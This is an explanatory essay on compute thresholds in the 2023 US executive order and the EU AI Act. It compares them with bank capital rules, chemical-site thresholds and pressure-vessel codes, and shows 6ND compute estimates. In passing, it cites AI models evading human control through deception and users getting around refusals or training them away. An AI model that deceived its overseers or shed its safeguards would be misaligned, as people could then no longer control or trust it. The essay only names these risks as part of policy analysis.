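# Training-compute thresholds in AI law: triggers for scrutiny, not safety standards

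## The demand for a safety standard and the unit the laws count

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that places extra obligations on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25. The order required developers of models above its threshold to give the government information about them. The EU act also requires developers to inform the authorities, and to assess and reduce the models' risks. A model on either side of a threshold may be safe or unsafe.

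Before either law existed, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, objected to AI regulation in general. They argued that regulators had no safety standard to enforce, meaning a test that defines what counts as safe enough and that a model can pass or fail. A count of operations is not such a test, so any law that relies on one faces the same objection.

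### What the researchers said was missing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that nobody had yet produced recommendations that a government could put into practice to keep AI systems under control. He argued that a rule requiring AI systems to be "safe and controllable" would "carry no weight", because the words had no precise meaning and engineers had no widely known method for building systems that fit them. Either problem alone would make the rule ineffective, since developers couldn't comply without a method and nobody could tell whether they had complied without a definition.

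Russell did not oppose regulation, and described what a workable rule might look like once the science had advanced enough. Regulators could specify design templates, and a developer would have to show that a program conformed to one before selling it or connecting it to the internet, much as Apple tests software before admitting it to the App Store. Companies could propose their own templates if they proved that the templates met the requirements for safety and control. Russell compared this to pharmaceuticals, where a company has to show in clinical trials that a drug is safe and works.

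In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for information on AI. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the request. MIRI, a nonprofit that worked on the theory of alignment, recommended against broad regulation in its reply and asked the government to encourage technical research on safety and control. It reasoned that experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and that AI research could do a great deal of good in the near term, which is a different argument from Russell's. MIRI came closer to his argument when it noted that many of the techniques engineers use to verify high-assurance software do not work on modern machine-learning algorithms.

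*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, gives the fullest account of why a missing technique matters to lawmakers. Critch used the phrase "governance demands" for social and political pressure on AI developers, such as the demand that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. Legislatures and professional bodies usually pass only demands that look achievable. If the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, a large company can easily maintain that the demand is impossible to meet. That is harder to maintain if someone has already published them. Critch therefore accepted the premise of the objection, but concluded that computer scientists should support governance by guessing which demands will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and starting on the solutions early. Daniel Filan replied under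 the post that many demands for accountability are unjust or do little for safety, as when an industry captures its regulator and the rules end up keeping newcomers out. On that view, a standard may not be worth enforcing even if developers can meet it.

Critch's post also illustrates how strict a pass mark might have to be. If people carry out some AI-related operation a million times and want to be just 55% sure that none of them ends in catastrophe, each operation has to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, because 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is roughly 0.55. Demonstrating such a low failure rate with 95% confidence would take around five million independent trials without a single failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Critch offered the calculation as a reason for basic research on how agents make decisions, and it should not be read as a proposed standard.

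Around the start of September 2022, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked why years of effort to get the large AI laboratories to cooperate had produced so few clear successes. In *AI coordination needs clear wins*, Hubinger wrote that one obvious hypothesis was that there was not yet much to coordinate on. Hubinger was discussing voluntary cooperation between companies, and thought some useful, concrete tasks were available.

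In the record from 2016 to 2022, then, only Russell states the objection plainly, though several others state part of it. Others restated it later, including some who wanted regulation soon. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists processes for setting standards first among three building blocks needed to regulate highly capable models, and so concedes that the standards did not yet exist. *Position* (2024) makes a broader complaint of the same kind, that gaps in the technical research and talent AI governance requires could limit what regulators can do about risk. Russell had meanwhile moved towards a more immediate measure, and Fortune (2023) reported that by September 2023 the proposal was a series of red lines for governments to set. Setting a red line requires less than defining safety, since it only means naming something a system must never do. It still leaves open how a developer would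 show that a system will never do it.

### What training does

Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels went ahead without that definition and selected models by training compute, a quantity engineers already knew how to count. Understanding this quantity requires knowing roughly how a developer makes a model.

The models in question are general-purpose, which in the EU AI Act means that they can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A large language model that writes software and drafts letters meets this definition, but a program that only plays chess does not, however well it plays. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the most detailed defence of these rules, uses "model" for the trained numbers and the source code, and "system" for everything a company builds around them, such as the interface customers use to send requests. Training compute is a property of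 the model, so it stays the same whether the company puts that model into a homework helper or a tool for hackers.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. At the start of training, the parameters are close to random and the model is useless. To train a language model, the developer first breaks a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

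Developers choose a model's architecture, its training data and the length of the training run, but they don't program its abilities by hand, and they discover much of what it can do only after training. *Frontier AI Regulation* says such models are hard to regulate partly because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

The long first run is called pre-training. Shorter rounds then shape the model for use. These include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training. It took no more than about 14% in the cases they knew of, except for one small robotics model that used twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for pre-training. Developers have since put far more compute into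 reinforcement learning, so those percentages are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

### Operations, and operations per second

All of this work is arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. Heim and Koessler prefer the term "operations", because chips can also train models on whole numbers and the practice of using decimals might change.

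The total is easy to confuse with a speed, and the usual abbreviations make things worse. Chip makers advertise how many operations their products perform per second, which careful writers put as FLOP/s and careless ones as FLOPS. The two quantities stand to each other as the distance a car has covered stands to its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, a chip made by Nvidia that many laboratories used for training in the early 2020s. Its rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running flat out for a week performs

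312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Multiplying by the number of chips gives an upper limit on the total for a training run, because real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and never sustain their rated speed. A developer with slow chips who trains for a year can reach the same total as one with fast chips who trains for a month, and a training-compute threshold applies equally to both. The US order had a second reporting rule based on capacity per second, but it applied to the possession of large computing clusters, regardless of what the owner ran on them.

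### An estimate from two numbers

Counting chips and hours is one way to arrive at the total. The other needs no information about hardware. For the kind of neural network behind today's language models, a good approximation is

C = 6ND,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run.

The six is the number of operations that training takes for each parameter and each token. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass, when the training program works out the corrections, takes about four. One multiplication and one addition find how the error depends on that parameter, and another pair carries the error back to the previous layer.

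Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the figure Meta published. In terms of the A100 example this is about 200,000 chip-weeks at full rated speed, or 20,000 chips for ten weeks. (Meta used a newer and faster chip.) The model lands nearly four times above the European line and at a bit more than a third of the American one. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training text would come to about 6.6 × 10^24 and fall below both.

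The formula ignores the operations a model spends on relating the tokens of a passage to one another, which are a small share of the total unless the passages are very long. In a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N has to count only the parameters used for a given token, which may be a small fraction of all of them. The formula also covers only a single run, so the developer has to add any later rounds of training separately.

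Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method of measurement existed when they wrote, but argue that the exact details are not critical because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is surely right for a model far above or below a threshold, but less convincing for one near it. A pre-training run of 9 × 10^24 operations is under the European threshold, but fine-tuning that used another 14%, Heim and Koessler's high case, would bring the total to just over 10^25. Whether the obligations apply to that developer would then depend on whether fine-tuning counts.

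### Why more compute has tended to give better models

Training compute became interesting to legislators because of a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose across more than seven orders of magnitude. Their work also made the 6ND estimate familiar. When the team divided compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. That gain looks small, but loss kept falling as compute increased, and a developer could forecast the improvement before paying for the run.

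Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the number of tokens. Until then, developers had built very large models and trained them on comparatively little text. To demonstrate their finding, the researchers trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had trained its earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, the two models took nearly the same compute to train, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. Chinchilla did better on almost every test, so performance depended a good deal on how the developer divided compute between model size and training text, as well as on the total.

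Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. The link between lower loss and greater ability is also empirical. Heim and Koessler report that models with lower loss have tended to do better on practical tasks such as answering questions. That link has since weakened in several ways, but through the early 2020s it was strong enough for companies to spend very large sums relying on it. Training compute for notable models doubled about every two years before 2010 and roughly every six months after that. At the faster pace, the compute used in the largest runs grew tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months.

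## How a trigger differs from a standard

After a legislature sets a threshold for the number of operations used in training, it still has to decide what happens when a developer exceeds it. The US and the EU used their thresholds as triggers, which determine whether an obligation applies. A safety standard would instead determine whether a model is safe enough.

Under a safety standard, someone examines the model, and a developer whose model fails has to repair or withdraw it. A compute trigger only determines which developers have to do extra work. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European trigger, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would be below it, but this doesn't establish that the larger model is dangerous or the smaller one safe. The extra work may well show that the larger model is harmless, and nobody has had to examine the smaller one. Heim and Koessler describe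 this role when they call a compute threshold an "initial filter", and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, describes it as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

The same body of law often contains both triggers and standards, and either can be a number. US banking law illustrates the difference well.

### Bank size and bank capital

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses a bank's size to decide how closely to supervise it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a banking company with $100 billion or more in total assets must undergo a stress test, in which the Fed estimates how the bank would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. The $100 billion threshold is a trigger for scrutiny, so a bank with $110 billion in assets must be tested even if it is in excellent health.

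The standard is the ratio of a bank's common equity tier 1 capital, or CET1, to its risk-weighted assets. CET1 is mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept, and losses use it up before they reach depositors. Risk weighting counts an ordinary company loan in full and a US government bond as zero. Under the federal regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Minimum capital requirements*, a bank "must maintain" a CET1 ratio of at least 4.5%. This minimum applies even to banks with well under $100 billion in assets, though small community banks may opt for a simpler ratio.

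Large banks have to hold more than the minimum. The Fed adds a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, which depends partly on how the bank did in the stress test, and a surcharge of at least 1% for banks whose failure could damage the global financial system. A bank that falls into its buffer has to limit its dividends and bonuses. The requirements in force in June 2026 included these, in percent of risk-weighted assets:

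| Bank | Minimum | Stress capital buffer | Surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 4.5 | 2.5 | none | 7.0 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Morgan Stanley | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| DB USA (Deutsche Bank) | 4.5 | 11.5 | none | 16.0 |

All four are above the same trigger, but the ratios they must meet range from 7% to 16%. The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test assumed that unemployment would rise to 10%, house prices would fall by 30% and share prices would fall by 58%. Under those conditions, the 32 banks in the test were projected to lose nearly $708 billion, and their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% (Federal Reserve, 2026). All 32 banks were above the trigger, and they all passed because their ratios stayed above the minimum.

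The results normally feed into each bank's buffer, but the Fed has frozen the buffers until 2027 while it revises its models. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Crossing the size trigger therefore leads to a measurement, which helps set a number the bank has to meet.

Moving a trigger changes which banks are covered without changing how sound any bank is. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising one of its triggers from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026) gives the regulator's estimate that the number of covered banks would fall from 38 to eight. The 30 banks no longer covered would still have the same loans, deposits and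 capital. Raising the 4.5% capital minimum, by contrast, would change which banks count as adequately capitalised.

Banks can also stay below a trigger on purpose. Banking Dive quotes the analyst Vivek Juneja's view that US Bancorp had been selling and securitising assets to delay reaching a $700 billion threshold. If so, the bank broke no rule, just as an AI developer would break none by ending a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

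Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, objected in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (2026) that asset thresholds take no account of a bank's activities, business model or risk profile. The same objection would apply almost word for word to compute thresholds. Banks also cross asset thresholds as the economy grows and prices rise, without becoming any riskier. Bowman suggested tying the thresholds to the size of the economy, which by Juneja's estimate would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $140–150 billion. By December 2026 the Fed was drafting a proposal to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

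### A bank that met the standard and failed

The Federal Reserve's review of its rules after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 shows that a trigger and a standard can go wrong separately. The bank's average assets passed $100 billion in 2021, but its capital requirements did not change at that point. It needed a common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio of 7%, including the buffer, and exceeded that every year from 2017 to 2022. At the end of 2022 it had $13.7 billion of CET1 capital against roughly $113 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.1%.

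The bank also held bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. The rules allowed it to ignore losses on bonds it might sell when it calculated its capital. Counting those losses would have lowered the ratio to 10.4%, still a comfortable pass. But the ratio measures how much a bank can afford to lose, and Silicon Valley Bank failed when depositors withdrew their money faster than it could raise cash.

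A separate standard, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It did not yet apply to Silicon Valley Bank. Fed staff later calculated that in February 2023 the bank would have met a reduced version of the rule, with 102.5% against the required 100%, but failed the full version with 82.6%, a shortfall of about $14 billion. The bank might have managed its cash differently had either version applied, according to the review.

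The trigger for the stress test was also flawed. Because of long transition periods, the bank's first supervisory stress test was due in 2024, a year after the bank failed. The test would have come in 2020 under the rules in force before Congress and the Fed relaxed them in 2018 and 2019.

Bank regulators have many past failures to learn from, and they still chose a capital ratio that a bank that was going to fail could meet. The AI safety standard that researchers asked for could also be wrong. But people can check afterwards whether a standard was wrong, as the Fed's staff did with the capital ratio, and they can't do this with a trigger because it contains no claim about safety.

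### Tonnes of chemicals and millimetres of steel

EU law on hazardous chemicals combines a precise trigger with a much vaguer requirement. The Seveso directive is named after an Italian town near a chemical plant that released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The current version (EU, 2012) gives two quantities in tonnes for each listed substance, one that triggers a lower tier of duties and one that triggers an upper tier. For potassium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient, the quantities are 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes in granular form, and 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes as crystals.

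An operator can't escape by storing several substances just below their limits. The operator divides each quantity by its limit and adds up the fractions, and the site belongs to the upper tier if the sum is at least 1. With 6,000 tonnes of granules and 2,500 tonnes of crystals, the calculation is

6,000/10,000 + 2,500/5,000 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1,

so the upper-tier duties apply, although neither substance reaches its own limit. Nothing in this arithmetic shows whether the site is safe. A badly run warehouse with 9,000 tonnes may be far more dangerous than a well-run one with 11,000.

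Under Article 10, the EU requires the operator of an upper-tier site to write a safety report demonstrating that they have identified possible major accidents, taken "the necessary measures" to prevent them and drawn up emergency plans. The report must also show "adequate safety and reliability" in the site's design, construction, operation and maintenance. The article does not put a number on "adequate", such as a maximum yearly probability of an explosion. A national authority examines the report and can prohibit the site from operating. An operator can therefore fail even though the law does not specify in advance what is good enough, so it is open to dispute whether such a duty is a standard at all.

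Engineers who build boilers and gas tanks work under a far more definite one. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a code for pressure vessels, which many US states have made law. For a cylindrical tank, the usual formula for the minimum thickness of the wall is

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P),

where P is the pressure the tank has to withstand, R its inside radius, S the stress the code allows for the metal, and E a factor for the quality of the welds, which is 1 for the best. Take a tank with a radius of 500 mm and a pressure of 1.5 megapascals, about 15 times that of the atmosphere. For a common grade of steel the code allows a stress of 138 megapascals, which is the stress at which that steel breaks divided by 3.5. With perfect welds the result is

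t = (1.5 × 500) / (138 − 0.9) ≈ 5.5 mm.

The tank's wall would fail the pressure-vessel code at 5 mm thick and pass at 6 mm, before any allowance for rust. The manufacturer then typically fills the finished tank with water at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure or more, and an inspector looks for leaks. The code also has a trigger, because it generally excludes vessels that work at 15 pounds per square inch or less. A flimsy tank that works at 10 pounds per square inch is outside the code, but its owner can't claim that it met the standard.

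Russell's proposed design templates for AI would be closer to this code than to the Seveso directive. But the code depends on knowledge that AI developers lack. Engineers can calculate the stress in a steel wall from the pressure on it, and they know the stress at which the steel fails. Nobody has a comparable formula for the chance that a language model will help someone build a weapon.

### Equal models, misplaced models and bans

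Suppose two models do equally well on every test, but one developer used 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the other 8 × 10^24. Only the first model meets the European trigger. A safety standard could not treat them differently unless they differed in something that matters for safety, such as how readily they refuse dangerous requests. Such pairs are quite possible. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. On the lower figure, a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could match an unimproved one pre-trained with 10^25. A trigger that separates equivalent models is inaccurate, and a legislature can look for a better proxy or change the threshold, whereas a standard that separated them would be wrong about the safety of at least one.

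A harmless model can also exceed the threshold. A developer might use 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model on poor data and end up with one too weak to help anyone do serious damage. The duties still apply, and the developer has to pay for an assessment that finds nothing. This wastes money, but requiring the assessment does not imply that the model is dangerous. The problem is more serious if the law imposes heavy restrictions based on compute alone. Heim and Koessler would permit precautionary restrictions above a threshold if regulators can lift them when they prove unnecessary.

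A compute threshold doesn't require anyone to look for dangers in a model that falls below it. A small model trained on data about viruses might be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models but would also lead to more assessments that find nothing. A developer can't cite a low operation count as evidence that its model is safe, just as a bank can't cite having only $60 billion in assets as evidence that it is sound.

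A government could also ban training runs above a compute threshold. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the cap as training methods improve. Such a cap resembles a standard because a training run either complies or does not. But compliance depends only on how much computing power the developer used, so a run above the cap would be illegal even if the resulting model were harmless. A cap also differs from a filter because reaching it does not lead to an examination.

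The case for banning very large models rests on the lack of a standard. If nobody can tell which of these models are safe, a government may prefer to allow none. But if the ban exempts developers who can prove their model is safe, it becomes a licensing scheme, and officials again need a way to judge the proof.

### What lawyers mean by a standard

A speed limit works much like Yudkowsky's ceiling, and it is also the stock example in a legal debate that uses "standard" differently. To lawyers, "do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule and "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. Louis Kaplow, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in a 1992 article that the difference is one of timing, because lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or official settles the content of a standard afterwards.

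This contrast concerns how precise the wording is, and it cuts across the difference between a trigger and a safety standard:

| | Precise wording (a lawyer's "rule") | Open wording (a lawyer's "standard") |
|---|---|---|
| Does this duty apply? | Training compute above 10^25 operations | The Fed may impose stricter requirements on a bank with $100–250 billion in assets if it finds this appropriate |
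| Is this safe enough? | A CET1 ratio of at least 4.5% | "Adequate safety and reliability" at a chemical site |

The open-ended trigger in the table dates from 2018, when Congress raised the general threshold for stricter bank requirements to $250 billion in assets and let the Fed decide whether to apply them to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. A year later the Fed replaced much of that discretion with fixed categories. Regulators often replace open wording with fixed rules once they have some experience with it.

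Courts have long enforced the duty to take reasonable care without an exact definition, working out what it requires one case at a time. A lawyer could use this history against Russell, who thought that a requirement for AI to be "safe and controllable" would carry no weight. Training compute could help courts apply the duty. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a court might treat a model's training compute as an indication of whether its developer could have foreseen the harm. But courts usually hear such cases after someone has been hurt. That is tolerable for road accidents, which are frequent and limited in scale, but much less so for the catastrophes that worried Russell, because the first case might come only after the kind of disaster the law was supposed to prevent.

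## How the US order and the EU AI Act use the number

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, broadly described the models that worried the White House by the harm they could help people do, but used precise numbers to decide which developers had to report to the government. The EU AI Act also connects a description of what a model can do to a count of operations, but it allows developers to dispute the connection.

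### The US definition and the interim numbers

The order was concerned with "dual-use foundation models". In export control, "dual-use" describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Under section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), a model belonged to this class only if it was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could be used in many contexts. It also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading human control through deception.

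Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, even if a company had trained it to refuse requests for nerve-gas recipes. This was presumably because users sometimes get around refusals, and anyone who has the model's parameters can train it to stop refusing.

To apply this definition, someone has to test whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon, and decide how much easier counts as "substantially." The order didn't define that amount, but it gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to produce guidelines for testing. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" under which developers would have to report, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they had trained it mainly on biological sequence data,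 such as the order of the building blocks in DNA or proteins.

The definition and the compute thresholds don't cover the same models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that could help a novice make a nerve agent would meet the definition but fall below the higher threshold. A weak model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would exceed that threshold without meeting the definition. A protein model with a few billion parameters might exceed the lower threshold, but it would be too small to meet the definition and its training data would be too narrow.

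The order dealt with this mismatch through the word "potential", requiring reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". On the most natural reading, the number was used to select models that might be dangerous, and the reports were meant to help the government find out whether they were. The order gave no reason for making the biological threshold a thousand times lower. A plausible reason is that a model trained only on genetic data uses none of its compute to learn to write prose or software, so it might become dangerous with far fewer operations.

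### Who had to report, and what

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting duties on developers and on owners of computing clusters, and to propose regulations for cloud companies, which rent out computing power.

| Who | Condition | What they had to report |
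|---|---|---|
| Companies developing a large model, or showing an intent to | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 mainly on biological sequences | Training under way or planned, who held the parameters, security measures, results of safety tests |
| Anyone who acquired, developed or held a large computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |
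| US cloud companies, under the regulations to be proposed | A foreign customer training a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of that size | The customer's identity and the training run |

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At half its rated speed, it would take about 23 days. Such a cluster would need around 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at 989 trillion operations per second. The cluster rule therefore showed the government who owned machines that could produce a reportable model within a month, even if no one had started training one.

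Cloud companies' reports were meant to cover models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary determined which models those were, the order included any model that exceeded both the operation count and the cluster size, without a separate test of whether it was dangerous.

A developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to report even if it could prove the model was harmless. But the order did not require the developer to get approval for the model or reach any particular test result. A company with alarming test results would have met its reporting duty by handing them over.

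### The proposed rule and the revocation

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report to it. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, proposed a permanent rule. The rule kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, but raised the networking speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they had a training run or cluster that met these tests, or planned one within six months.

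The proposed rule made it clearer than the order did that planned training was enough to require a report. The order's interim threshold covered a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, even though the reports were supposed to include training that had not yet begun.

The bureau never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. Congress had never enacted the 10^26 threshold, so the president could remove it without Congress. In Europe, the equivalent threshold is in a law passed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

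### The lower European threshold

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider is roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks. A company therefore has to work out whether its model is general-purpose before it considers the threshold of 10^25.

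The act gives no number for deciding when a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supplied one in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model is probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

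The Commission derived its figure of 10^23 operations from a number of parameters. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of around that size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that it had proposed 10^22 for consultation. It raised the figure after deciding that the smallest of its original example models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them purely for research.

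Two of the eight models illustrate why parameters alone would be a poor guide. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The other has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 floating-point operations. This puts it above the threshold, even though the larger model is below it.

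Even so, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 still qualifies if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

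### From 10^25 operations to "systemic risk"

Article 51 of the act sets the higher threshold. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities".

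*Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains why the EU AI Act uses training compute. According to the recital, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the act came into force. The legislators called 10^25 an initial threshold and expected the Commission to adjust it and add benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

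So the act's classification rests on two inferences, that a model with a high enough operation count is among the most capable and that a model this capable poses systemic risk. Either inference can be wrong for a particular model. A model may be weak despite its compute, or a highly capable one may have some feature that keeps it from causing large-scale harm.

The standard for "high-impact capabilities" is also relative. The Commission expects it to rise as models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations might have been among the best in 2023, and an identical one released in 2026 would not be, but the law would presume that both have high-impact capabilities.

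The Commission can specify other measures of capability. In its 2025 guidelines, it noted that until it does so, only the compute thresholds oblige a provider to notify it. A developer that matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 operations would have no duty to notify the Commission, even though its model would fit the act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

### A reporting line and a rebuttable presumption

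The US and EU thresholds have different legal effects. Under the US order, a developer who exceeded 10^26 operations had to report, regardless of what it could prove about the model. The developer could dispute only the operation count. This kind of reporting threshold requires no conclusion about the model, and lawmakers can defend it by showing that the reports are worth having.

The EU AI Act sets a rebuttable presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, and the heavier duties follow from that conclusion. Lawyers use such presumptions when the fact that matters is hard to establish but a related fact is easy to establish. Many common-law courts, for example, presume that a person who has been missing without a trace for seven years is dead. This lets the family settle the estate without a body, but the presumption fails if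 the person turns out to be alive.

The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the provider, who has to show that its model does not match the best on the market. If the evidence is poor, the model stays in the class. Without the presumption, the Commission would have to show that each model did match the best before its provider had any obligations. The presumption suits a field in which developers know far more about their models than officials do.

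Officials could apply the US reporting threshold with only a reliable count of training compute. To judge a rebuttal under the EU Act, the Commission must decide whether a model is as capable as the most advanced ones, which requires tests. A provider whose rebuttal succeeds has shown that its model is less capable than those models, or that some unusual feature prevents systemic risk, but not that the model is safe in every other respect.

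### Notice before training

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or it "becomes known" that the model will, whichever comes first.

Providers can usually tell before a large training run ends whether it will exceed 10^25, because they reserve chips and budget for it months ahead. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives this reasoning and adds that early notice matters most for models whose parameters the developer plans to publish, since protective measures are harder to apply after people have downloaded them.

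The Commission goes further and expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider's two weeks to give notice begin then. If it doesn't, the provider must keep tracking its compute use during training and after release, because later training of the same model adds to the total. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

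The duty to notify is hard to apply when a company is not yet sure how long it will train. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that the duty should arise when the company commits resources to pre-training. They also wanted more clarity on how certain a company must be that it will exceed the threshold.

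### Arguing that the model is an exception

Under Article 52, a provider may submit arguments with its notice that its model, although it meets the requirement, "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

To contest the presumption, a provider can show that its model is not among the most capable. It can submit benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them based on scaling laws. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the tools the model will be able to use. It also considers how far the operation count exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations will need better evidence than one trained with 1.1 × 10^25. The arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

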